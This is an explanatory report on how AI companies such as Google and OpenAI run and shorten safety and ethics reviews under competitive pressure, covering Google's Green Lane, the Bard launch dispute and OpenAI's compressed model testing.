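# Fast-track safety and ethics review at AI companies, and whether competition weakens it

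## What safety and ethics review is, and how it gets shortened

Safety review is a developer's own check of an AI model or product for possible harm before release. Reviewers might test whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. Ethics review is the part in which they check whether a product is fair, lawful and consistent with the company's stated principles. They might look, for example, at whether an image generator draws every nurse as a woman. Companies do most of this work under rules they wrote themselves, though California and the European Union now impose some legal duties on developers of the most advanced models.

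Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several developers have reportedly shortened or relaxed their reviews to keep up with rivals. The best-known case is Google's Green Lane, a fast-track review that ran from 2023 to 2026. A fast-track review is a shorter or lighter review than the normal one, used for some products. The usual explanation is that companies want a first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from releasing before rivals. The worry is that reviews will erode, meaning they become less able to find or stop problems. A review can become faster without eroding, though people often treat the two as the same.

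Review takes place at two levels, the model and the product. A model is the trained system, such as Google's Gemini, and a product is something a company builds on it, such as a search feature or a phone assistant. One model can be used in many products, so Google reviews models and products separately.

### How Google reviews a product

In its ethics review, Google checks projects against the AI Principles it adopted in 2018. The version in Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) has seven aims, including avoiding unfair bias and building in privacy. It also lists four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Jen Gennai, who had led user research in Google's trust and safety group, set up a team in 2018 to put the principles into practice, according to Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director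 of Responsible Innovation*.

Six months after the principles came out, Google described three groups of reviewers. The responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, handled daily operations and first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies. A council of senior executives took the most difficult cases.

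Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, divides review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. At intake, any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through a running list of research papers, product ideas and other projects. In 2022, Google concentrated its reviews on the areas where it saw the most risk, such as surveillance and AI-made fake media.

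In the analysis, reviewers weigh the scale of a technology's possible benefits and harms. They consult in-house specialists in privacy, security and fairness, and they apply precedents, much as a court does. The 2022 guidance defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers were also supposed to count the harm of not launching. For example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease may raise privacy concerns, but holding it back also harms patients.

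Reviewers then decide whether the company should pursue the application. If the decision could affect several products, it goes to the executive council, and the outcome can become a precedent for later cases. Adjustment covers the changes reviewers ask for, such as a test for unfair bias or a restriction on use. In practice, decision and adjustment overlap because approval often depends on the changes.

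Imagen, a Google model that turns text into pictures, went through this whole process. Reviewers foresaw deepfakes, violent scenes and pornography, and at first the company blocked Imagen and a sister model, Parti, from drawing people at all, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models complained, especially since other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, so they loosened the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Google still declined to release Imagen to the public, because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to gender stereotypes.

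Refusals like that are rare. Google had done more than 100 reviews in the first six months, and most of the projects fitted the principles. It held back a small number, including a general-purpose facial recognition service for outside programmers, a decision that Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says it took "despite potential business opportunities". In 2022 the central team did hundreds of reviews, and reviewers approved the majority on condition that the product team applied their suggestions. LaMDA, the chatbot model that Google was testing with outsiders that year, had gone through eleven reviews. So review works mostly by changing products that go on to launch, and counting blocked launches would miss most of any weakening in review.

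The central team was never the only reviewer, because Google's cloud, hardware and health divisions ran their own versions of the process. By the time of Google's *Progress Report* (2026), review was spread more widely. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves models, while applications go through the company's launch software, central expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of product. The process uses both human specialists and automated tests. In 2025, one team ran more than 350 red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults.

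### How a developer tests a model

Developers also test their most capable models for extreme dangers. They publish a policy, called a safety framework, that states which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards each one requires.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets thresholds of ability in each area. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat.

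Testing starts with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may be near a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model is below the threshold, conclude that it is above, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve manual probing by experts or a study by an outside laboratory.

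If the model is above the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", though the board may reverse their decisions. The people closest to the evidence therefore advise someone who also answers for the company's commercial results. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document on its legal duties in California and Europe and kept this framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

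Other developers divide the authority differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide together under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). When their case relies heavily on marginal risk, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models.

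Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) permits release only once "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but its governance section doesn't identify that body. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the section as thin and the framework as too reliant on internal judgment. The criticism is fair, because outsiders who don't know who could refuse a release will struggle to find out whether anyone overruled them.

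The public sees the result in a system card (some companies call it a model card), the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, came out in September and runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, and the model's behavior as an autonomous agent, among other subjects. It reports some unflattering results, including that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

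A reader of a system card also needs to know which version of the model the developer tested and who ran the tests. Developers save checkpoints during training, and a checkpoint may differ from the released version. Anthropic's card reports on final versions unless it states otherwise. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but it also gave external testers access before release to look for dangers, and it considered their findings when deciding whether to launch.

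### Ways to shorten a review

A company in a hurry can save time at almost any of these points.

- It sends fewer products to full review, and the rest launch after a light check or none.
- Reviewers lower the pass mark, so a fault that used to block a launch no longer does.
- Product teams review their own work, and central reviewers see only what those teams refer to them.
- Testers get less time, so they run fewer tests or try less hard at each one.
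- Testers examine an earlier checkpoint while training continues, and nobody repeats the tests on the version that users get.
- Software makes the decision: a questionnaire or a test score clears the product without a person looking at it.
- The company releases the product as an "experiment" or "preview" and holds it to the looser standard of a trial, even if anyone can use it.
- Executives overrule the reviewers and launch over their objections.
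- The company rewrites the criteria, so a product that would have failed under the old rules passes under the new ones without needing an exception.

Some ways of shortening review are already part of ordinary written policy. Google runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, but repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier verdict. A low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, may skip the full assessment. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures on a smaller model derived from a larger one already found to be below the "High" threshold. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

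Labels can make review sound lighter or stricter than it is. Google offered LaMDA to the public through AI Test Kitchen, a site for experimental applications, but the release still went through multiple reviews. The "Fast-track" provision in OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group deal urgently with a newly discovered danger and does not provide for lighter review.

### Speed and erosion

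Suppose a company launches 200 products a year, and ten of them have a serious fault. It adopts a sorting rule that sends 50 products to full review and the other 150 through a light route. If all ten faulty products are among the 50, the company has cut its reviewers' caseload by three-quarters and missed nothing it would have caught before. If three are among the 150, it has saved the same amount of time, but three faults reach the public. Someone therefore has to check the products that took the light route to find out whether review has weakened, because the time saved can't show this.

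Reviewers can also reuse an earlier decision instead of arguing the same case twice, which does no harm as long as the new case really resembles the old one. OpenAI expects most of its releases to need few new safeguards, because those from earlier releases still apply. Automation can also be harmless, or even an improvement, if the automated test catches what a person would have caught. Under its framework, OpenAI uses deep dives partly to check that its automated tests still give correct results. A company that kept the automated tests but dropped those checks would have no way of noticing when the tests stopped working.

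By contrast, the only effect of a lower pass mark is to let through things that the old mark would have stopped. That may be justified if the old mark was blocking harmless products, but it still reduces what review can stop.

Cutting testing time usually falls somewhere between these cases because of how ability tests work. Testers have to draw an ability out of a model, which developers call elicitation, and a model can look harmless only because they didn't try hard enough. Hurried tests therefore tend to err toward passing the model. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what its model can do.

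In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving their elicitation, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that the risk from these lapses was minimal. It then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This allowed more careful testing, but a model could also go twice as long without it. Whether the change strengthened or weakened review overall depends on how fast the models were improving between rounds.

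A claim that competition has weakened safety review at some company contains four separate questions:

1. Did review change?
2. Did it become weaker?
3. Did a rival's move cause the change?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

A leaked memo or a revised policy can establish whether a company's review process changed. Showing that the process became weaker requires either evidence of what the new version misses or a change that could only weaken it, such as a lower pass mark.

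Showing that competition caused a policy change is harder. In the Imagen case, employees pointed to other companies' models when they objected to the ban on drawing people. But the researchers tested a replacement safeguard before they loosened the rule, and the model stayed unreleased. Timing alone proves little because some company releases a new model every few weeks, so almost any policy change will follow a rival's launch. Better evidence would be a document or a participant's account that links the decision to the rival, or a comparison with a similar company that faced less pressure.

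Even if competition is shown to be linked to shorter review, the change might have happened anyway. OpenAI said it was using more automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often. A company with no competitors might have made the same choice, or it might have felt less need to release so often. OpenAI's explanation isn't enough to tell which.

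## Google's fast-track lane from 2023 to 2026

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but judged it too risky to release. Three people with knowledge of the process described this decision to the New York Times for an April 2023 article, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google first let outsiders use a later chatbot, LaMDA, in August 2022, and only in a limited version.

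Companies were wary of such systems because language models state falsehoods and pick up racist and sexist attitudes from the internet text they learn from. Google had more reason to be careful because its Photos service had labeled pictures of a Black programmer and a friend "gorillas" in 2015. By 2018, Google still hadn't fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed all results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey". Bloomberg recalled the episode in an investigation that drew on 18 current and former Google workers, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One of the former employees said engineers had so little access to Google's most advanced models that they often tested ideas on other companies' models first.

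Late in 2020, Google stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI research team, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models. Both were out of the company by February 2021. Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. More than a dozen of Bloomberg's sources called their removal a turning point. Google then promised to double its AI ethics team, but one former employee said managers kept discouraging work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work".

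So employees were already fighting over review before ChatGPT put pressure on Google, and the company may have been about to become less cautious anyway. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. The Washington Post reported this in January 2023, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

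### The code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. About three weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". According to reporting quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), he told several department heads to switch to helping develop and launch AI products. They included the heads of research and of trust and safety, which helped check products for harm.

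Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, had spent little time at the company since leaving their daily roles in 2019. In December they came back for several meetings about the rival chatbot and approved plans to put more chatbot features into Google's search engine.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer and president of global affairs, relayed the order to research and safety executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful panel that reviews the company's AI plans. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard for releases and that the council should fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation team, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff, and the Times reviewed a recording. She said Walker told the council, "This is the company priority. What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Gennai also said some of the executives answered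 that they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai's account is second-hand, but it's better evidence than most company leaks because she attended the meeting and was explaining it to people who had to act on it, rather than to a reporter.

Gennai also met her team in December to discuss what the new pace would mean for them. Google scores products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. Engineers would still have to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety. But on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said a product "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and still launch, according to Bloomberg.

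Google may have lowered its pass mark, but Bloomberg didn't report the previous fairness mark or how Google calculates the score. If the score is the share of bias tests that a product passes, a product at 80% would fail twenty times as many tests as one at 99%. If it is based on a checklist of precautions, the gap could mean much less. Gennai was also describing what might be acceptable, and nobody has shown that any product launched with a score in the 80s. Google didn't address the figures in its statement to Bloomberg, but said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its principles.

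### The Green Lane

Almost everything public about the Green Lane comes from one article, which the New York Times published in January 2023 and Khaleej Times reprinted. The article's reporters had seen an internal Google slide presentation and spoken to two people who knew about the plans. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

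To release that many products, Pichai had tried to speed up approvals. The company had "established a fast-track review process called the 'Green Lane' initiative", which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. The slides also included plans to find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing the technology.

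The Times described the lane as already existing and the other two measures as intentions. A few days later, however, The Washington Post wrote that Google had "proposed" a green lane. The Post had interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, but it cited the Times on this point, so its wording isn't independent evidence that the lane was still a proposal. The Times is the better source because its reporters had seen the slides.

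Even so, the slide may have called the lane established before it changed how anyone worked. The Times didn't report which products qualified for the lane, how much time it saved, which checks it left out or whether a reviewer could send a product back to the normal route. Its reporters wrote that the consequences were "not yet clear". The two long investigations of Bard that followed in April 2023 don't mention the lane by name, so it isn't certain that Bard, Google's best-known launch of the period, went through it. There is also no public account of whether or when Google closed the lane.

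The slides were more specific about standards. For the chatbot version of search, Google's priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products it had "a lower bar", and would try to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for example by blocking certain words. This compares search with other products in the same year, so it doesn't by itself show that standards fell. A company could reasonably ask more of a search engine that people rely on for facts than of an app that makes phone wallpaper, another of the planned products. The word "recalibrate" is stronger evidence of a drop, because it describes a change over time, and in a plan to release more products faster it can hardly have meant taking less risk.

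Google was planning to speed up approvals even though it also had a reason to go slower. One of its main safeguards was its set of tools for spotting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content. When Google compared them with the results OpenAI reported for itself, its tools were worse in every category. They were also less accurate than people.

Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the company continued to test its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe" and was considering the technology's broader effects on society. In that statement, she did not say whether Google had a fast-track lane.

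### How Bard got through review

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, the same month Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. A Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

Google asked employees to try Bard before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked it for advice on landing a plane and regularly got instructions that would lead to a crash. A third reported answers about scuba diving that would probably cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg saw screenshots of the discussion, so there's little doubt that staff reported these faults. It's harder to know how common the faults were, because people who test a chatbot informally tend to share its worst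 answers.

In March, two reviewers from Gennai's team submitted a formal risk evaluation. They believed Bard wasn't ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the release, according to two people who spoke to the Times. Those people said Gennai then changed the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Bloomberg's sources similarly said she overruled an evaluation that said Bard could cause harm. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

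Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision hadn't been hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

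Much of this is compatible with the charge, because a manager can add risks to a list and also rate them as less serious. Gennai's explanation that reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether to proceed would also be a reason to remove their recommendation. People still dispute whether she made the dangers look smaller than the evidence warranted, and nobody outside Google can settle that without comparing the two versions of the document.

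It also matters whether the senior leaders knew that the two people who did the evaluation had advised against the launch. If they knew, the review had found the problem and executives accepted the risk. Otherwise, the advice was lost before it reached the people making the decision. Google's remark about internal debates suggests that the leaders knew of some disagreement, but in the replies that the two outlets printed, Gennai didn't say whether they knew about the recommendation itself.

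Under Google's published review process, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application and refer the widest-reaching decisions to executives. Passing a hard case to executives was therefore normal, but telling reviewers not to judge whether a product should launch departed from that process. The justification was that Bard was an experiment, but Google had also called its public trial of LaMDA experimental, and LaMDA still went through multiple reviews. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also used the word because they thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if they were called "experiments".

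Some people in the field make a more respectable case for releasing a product as an experiment. They hold that a developer can deal with the predictable risks in advance but will learn about the rest only from real users, so a small public launch with warnings is a form of testing. This argument works best when the launch is small and the company is prepared to withdraw the product. Google started with only some users, but it also said it would soon build generative AI into its search engine, which suggests that it already expected the technology to stay.

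Bloomberg also found people at Google who thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The comparison is about marginal risk, since a slightly safer chatbot from Google might reduce harm if people were going to use one anyway. But the two reviewers were judging whether Bard itself was ready, and they could be right about that even if every rival was worse.

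Bloomberg's 18 sources were current or former Google workers, while the Times drew on 15 people at Google and Microsoft. The two counts shouldn't be added together, since some people may have spoken to both. Reporters also tend to hear more from unhappy employees than from those who thought a launch went fine. But the two investigations agree on the main events, and both rest partly on internal documents. Gennai's replies confirm that an evaluation took place and that she altered it.

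### What the old review was worth

Google had no strict, company-wide ethics review that the Green Lane could have weakened. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary". Google's cloud division reviewed its customer deals and products, research papers had a separate check, and Gennai's team had to review AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Other projects didn't necessarily get an ethics review, although some teams asked for advice voluntarily.

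This fits the hundreds of reviews Google reported for 2022, because a company of its size could do hundreds and still leave out many products. It also means that a fast-track review could be an improvement for a team that would otherwise have skipped review, though it would be a loss for one that used to volunteer for a full review. The public record doesn't show how many teams were in each position.

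Voluntary review is also easy to weaken without changing any rule, because a team with a launch date to meet can stop asking for advice and leave no written record of the decision. The ethics staff Bloomberg interviewed said they had orders not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them, and some said speaking up had become futile. Reviewers who feel that way may raise fewer objections even if the written procedure stays the same. Google responded with the same general statement about continued investment, though layoffs in January had removed at least three people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs.

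Critics also disagreed about whom Google's earlier caution had protected. Some Google employees were frustrated with the safety process because they thought the company held back advanced technology for fear of bad publicity over problems such as biased models. Gebru told the Post that the people warning of harm had never had much power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." In her view, Google had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT appeared to threaten its core business.

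Google's own leaders have since said similar things. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reported that Brin said in December 2025 that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". Semafor's *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* reported in May 2026 that Fox, a senior executive in charge of search, believed Google's brand had required it to let a competitor go first and get people used to less reliable information. Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot's single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and the company might be liable if the answer was harmful or copied.

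If this is right, competition made caution riskier for Google more than it corrupted an ethical process. Before November 2022, waiting protected Google's reputation and did the company little harm, but afterward it might lose Google its search business. This strengthens the link to competition because it explains why the same executives would behave so differently within a few weeks.

The harm from relaxing a rule designed to avoid embarrassment is harder to judge. Such a rule will block some harmless products and allow some harms that nobody would notice, so relaxing it isn't automatically bad for the public. But products that would embarrass a company are often also unsafe, as Bard was. Its diving advice, which could be fatal, was embarrassing for Google mainly because it was dangerous for divers.

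### Where the reviewers went

Gennai's team did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including Bard's, according to Google's annual report. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, OODA Loop's excerpt of a January 2024 WIRED article, gives the figure. With about 30 people, the team averaged roughly 17 reviews per member, or one every three weeks if everyone worked alone. Google therefore didn't abandon ethics review in the rush, but we can't tell from the count whether each review was as thorough as before.

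By then Google was splitting up the team, though without layoffs. Gennai left her post in January 2024 and became an adviser on AI ethics and compliance, and four people familiar with the changes said Google was restructuring the group. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but wouldn't give details.

Some of the staff had been uneasy since 2022, when Google moved them into a compliance unit within global affairs, the division that Walker headed. Google said the move would centralise governance across its products, but *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED article, reported that some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than consumers. The people reviewing Bard therefore worked in the division run by Walker, who had told the review council to get in line.

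In April 2024, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central Trust and Safety group. In *Building for our AI future*, he also told employees that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming.

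Google said the changes in the memo were meant to "improve velocity and execution", so speed was clearly a motive for the reorganisation as a whole. But common launch requirements could strengthen review, especially at a company where much of it had been voluntary. Fox Business reported in *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* that the changes followed a public row over biased answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot and model family. That row put pressure on Google beyond competition from rivals, and gave it an obvious reason to test its next product harder.

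Over the following year, Google's public account of its reviews contrasted with its founders' messages. In February 2025, Google (2025) described governance covering the whole life of an AI product, and said that more than 300 of its published research papers on AI risk informed its launch evaluations and safeguards. At about the same time, Brin sent a memo to hundreds of DeepMind employees telling them to stop building "nanny products". The Verge published the memo in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* and interpreted it as pressure to win the AI race. Neither document shows how a particular review went. That spring, Google was also late to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

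In August 2026, Google was behind again. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, that OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models, and that several senior researchers had left Google for competitors. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that Brin was working to motivate the staff, as he had after ChatGPT came out. On August 5, Pichai announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, would hand over daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu would report directly to Pichai and wouldn't take the title of DeepMind chief executive, according to Fortune (2026).

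Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the change. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

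The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Drecksler (2026), summarizing Woo's article in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, reports that some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

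In 2024 Google argued that responsibility staff should sit close to the people who build the models. Two years later it moved a large group of them away, saying this would bring them closer to other responsibility staff. Reviewers who sit with the builders learn about changes early, but they answer to managers who want to launch. Moving them out could make them more independent if their new managers had no stake in the release. But their new division, global affairs, does have a stake, because its job includes defending the company to governments, and a damaging test result could make that harder. Members of the ethics team had feared something close to this when they moved into the same division in 2022.

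The effect will depend on practical details that Google hasn't explained publicly, such as whether testers keep the same access to unreleased models and the same right to object to a launch. If they do, the new reporting line may change little. If they have to ask the Gemini teams for each checkpoint, they could easily get less access and get it later. So far, the staff's warning is an informed prediction, and nobody has pointed to a danger that the team missed because of the move.

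### The four questions

Google's review changed. The slides set out a faster route to approval and plans for teams to review their own work, and Walker told senior executives to fast-track AI projects. Gennai told her team to expect compromises and altered the evaluation of Bard. The evidence is much better for the winter of 2022–23 than for later years. Google reorganised its reviewers repeatedly between 2024 and 2026, but outsiders know little about how their daily work changed.

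There is good evidence that review weakened in that first winter. If Google accepted fairness scores of 80% or 85%, it would let through products that a 99% threshold would stop. Reviewers of Bard also lost the power to recommend against a launch, or learned that they didn't have it. The evidence doesn't show a general decline lasting until 2026. Google did more than 500 reviews in 2023, then promised common launch requirements and more red-teaming. Measuring how much review weakened would require comparing the faults that reviewers caught before and after the Green Lane, which no one outside Google has done.

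Few cases of hurried review have such direct evidence of a rival's influence. The founders came back to discuss ChatGPT, and Pichai declared the code red within weeks of its release. Gennai told her reviewers that compromises might be necessary to pick up the pace of releases. For the 2026 move, the evidence of competitive pressure is little more than timing. Google was trailing its competitors when it transferred the responsibility staff, but that explanation doesn't appear in any public document or participant's account.

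Some of this loosening would probably have happened without ChatGPT. If Lemoine was right, Google meant to release LaMDA by the end of 2022, and a wider release would have required it to relax its caution somewhat. Its engineers had spent years asking to put chatbots into search, and its ethics staff had complained since at least 2020 of being ignored. It's harder to believe that Google would have planned more than 20 AI products for one year, or launched Bard in March 2023 over its own reviewers' objections, if no other company had released a popular chatbot first.

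## Reports of hurried review at other developers

Like Google staff, current and former employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have complained of rushed reviews, in their case to reporters. In 2026, several former OpenAI insiders also testified in court about how the company handled safety. The OpenAI reports are the most precise about time, so they give the best idea of what a shorter review leaves out.

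### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Three people told the newspaper that some of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the testing to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

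A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team gave the Post a milder account, also anonymously. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

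The team also held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

The fallback plan was sensible. Testers who face a fixed launch date may be tempted to play down a bad result because reporting it could stop the launch. With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by launching a different model on the same date. But the plan could work only if the tests caught the problem within the week, and it gave the advisory group no extra time to disagree with the testers.

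Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had initially held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. OpenAI also wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks.

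OpenAI and its critics agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Their complaint is reasonable, because the procedure is meant for much more dangerous models later on. The Post didn't name any rival that OpenAI was trying to beat with the May date.

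### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks. Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

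OpenAI was preparing to release o3, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, when someone involved in testing it said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes the remark and repeats the Financial Times's report that people testing GPT-4 had found dangerous capabilities two months into their work.

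Testers who stopped after a week would presumably have missed those capabilities in GPT-4. A week might be enough to find the same ones in o3, since by 2025 testers knew where to look and could reuse existing tests. OpenAI said it had also automated some of its tests. But a list of known dangers helps least with abilities that no earlier model had, and more capable models are the most likely to have them.

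The Financial Times' sources also criticised two shortcuts in the testing. One involved fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model on specialised material. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might fine-tune a model on biology data, so a developer can do the same first to learn how dangerous the result would be. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task, but it gave no such result for any newer model.

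Outsiders can check this criticism against OpenAI's published report, so they don't have to trust anonymous sources. The criticism also points to a gap in the testing, because if the older model is weaker, its fine-tuned score doesn't measure how capable a stronger model could become with the same extra training.

The other shortcut was testing earlier checkpoints. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Whether that is good enough depends on what training came afterward and how close the checkpoint was to a danger threshold. A little more training probably wouldn't matter if the checkpoint scored far below the threshold, but a checkpoint just under it would need testing again. OpenAI could answer the criticism by running the same tests on both versions and publishing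 both sets of scores.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests and that it described its methods openly. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that no law at the time required companies to tell the public what their models could really do.

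Other evidence is more favorable to OpenAI. In late 2024, Sherwood News interviewed people who had red-teamed OpenAI's models, and most of them thought the process was robust and well thought out. However, OpenAI had chosen to give these testers access, and they spoke before the Financial Times published its report.

Later in 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, then had outside assessors examine the methods and results over several weeks. So OpenAI could still take its time over a release when it thought the risk called for it. But the test was hard to skip because anyone would be able to fine-tune gpt-oss, so this case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI reviews models that people can only use through its servers.

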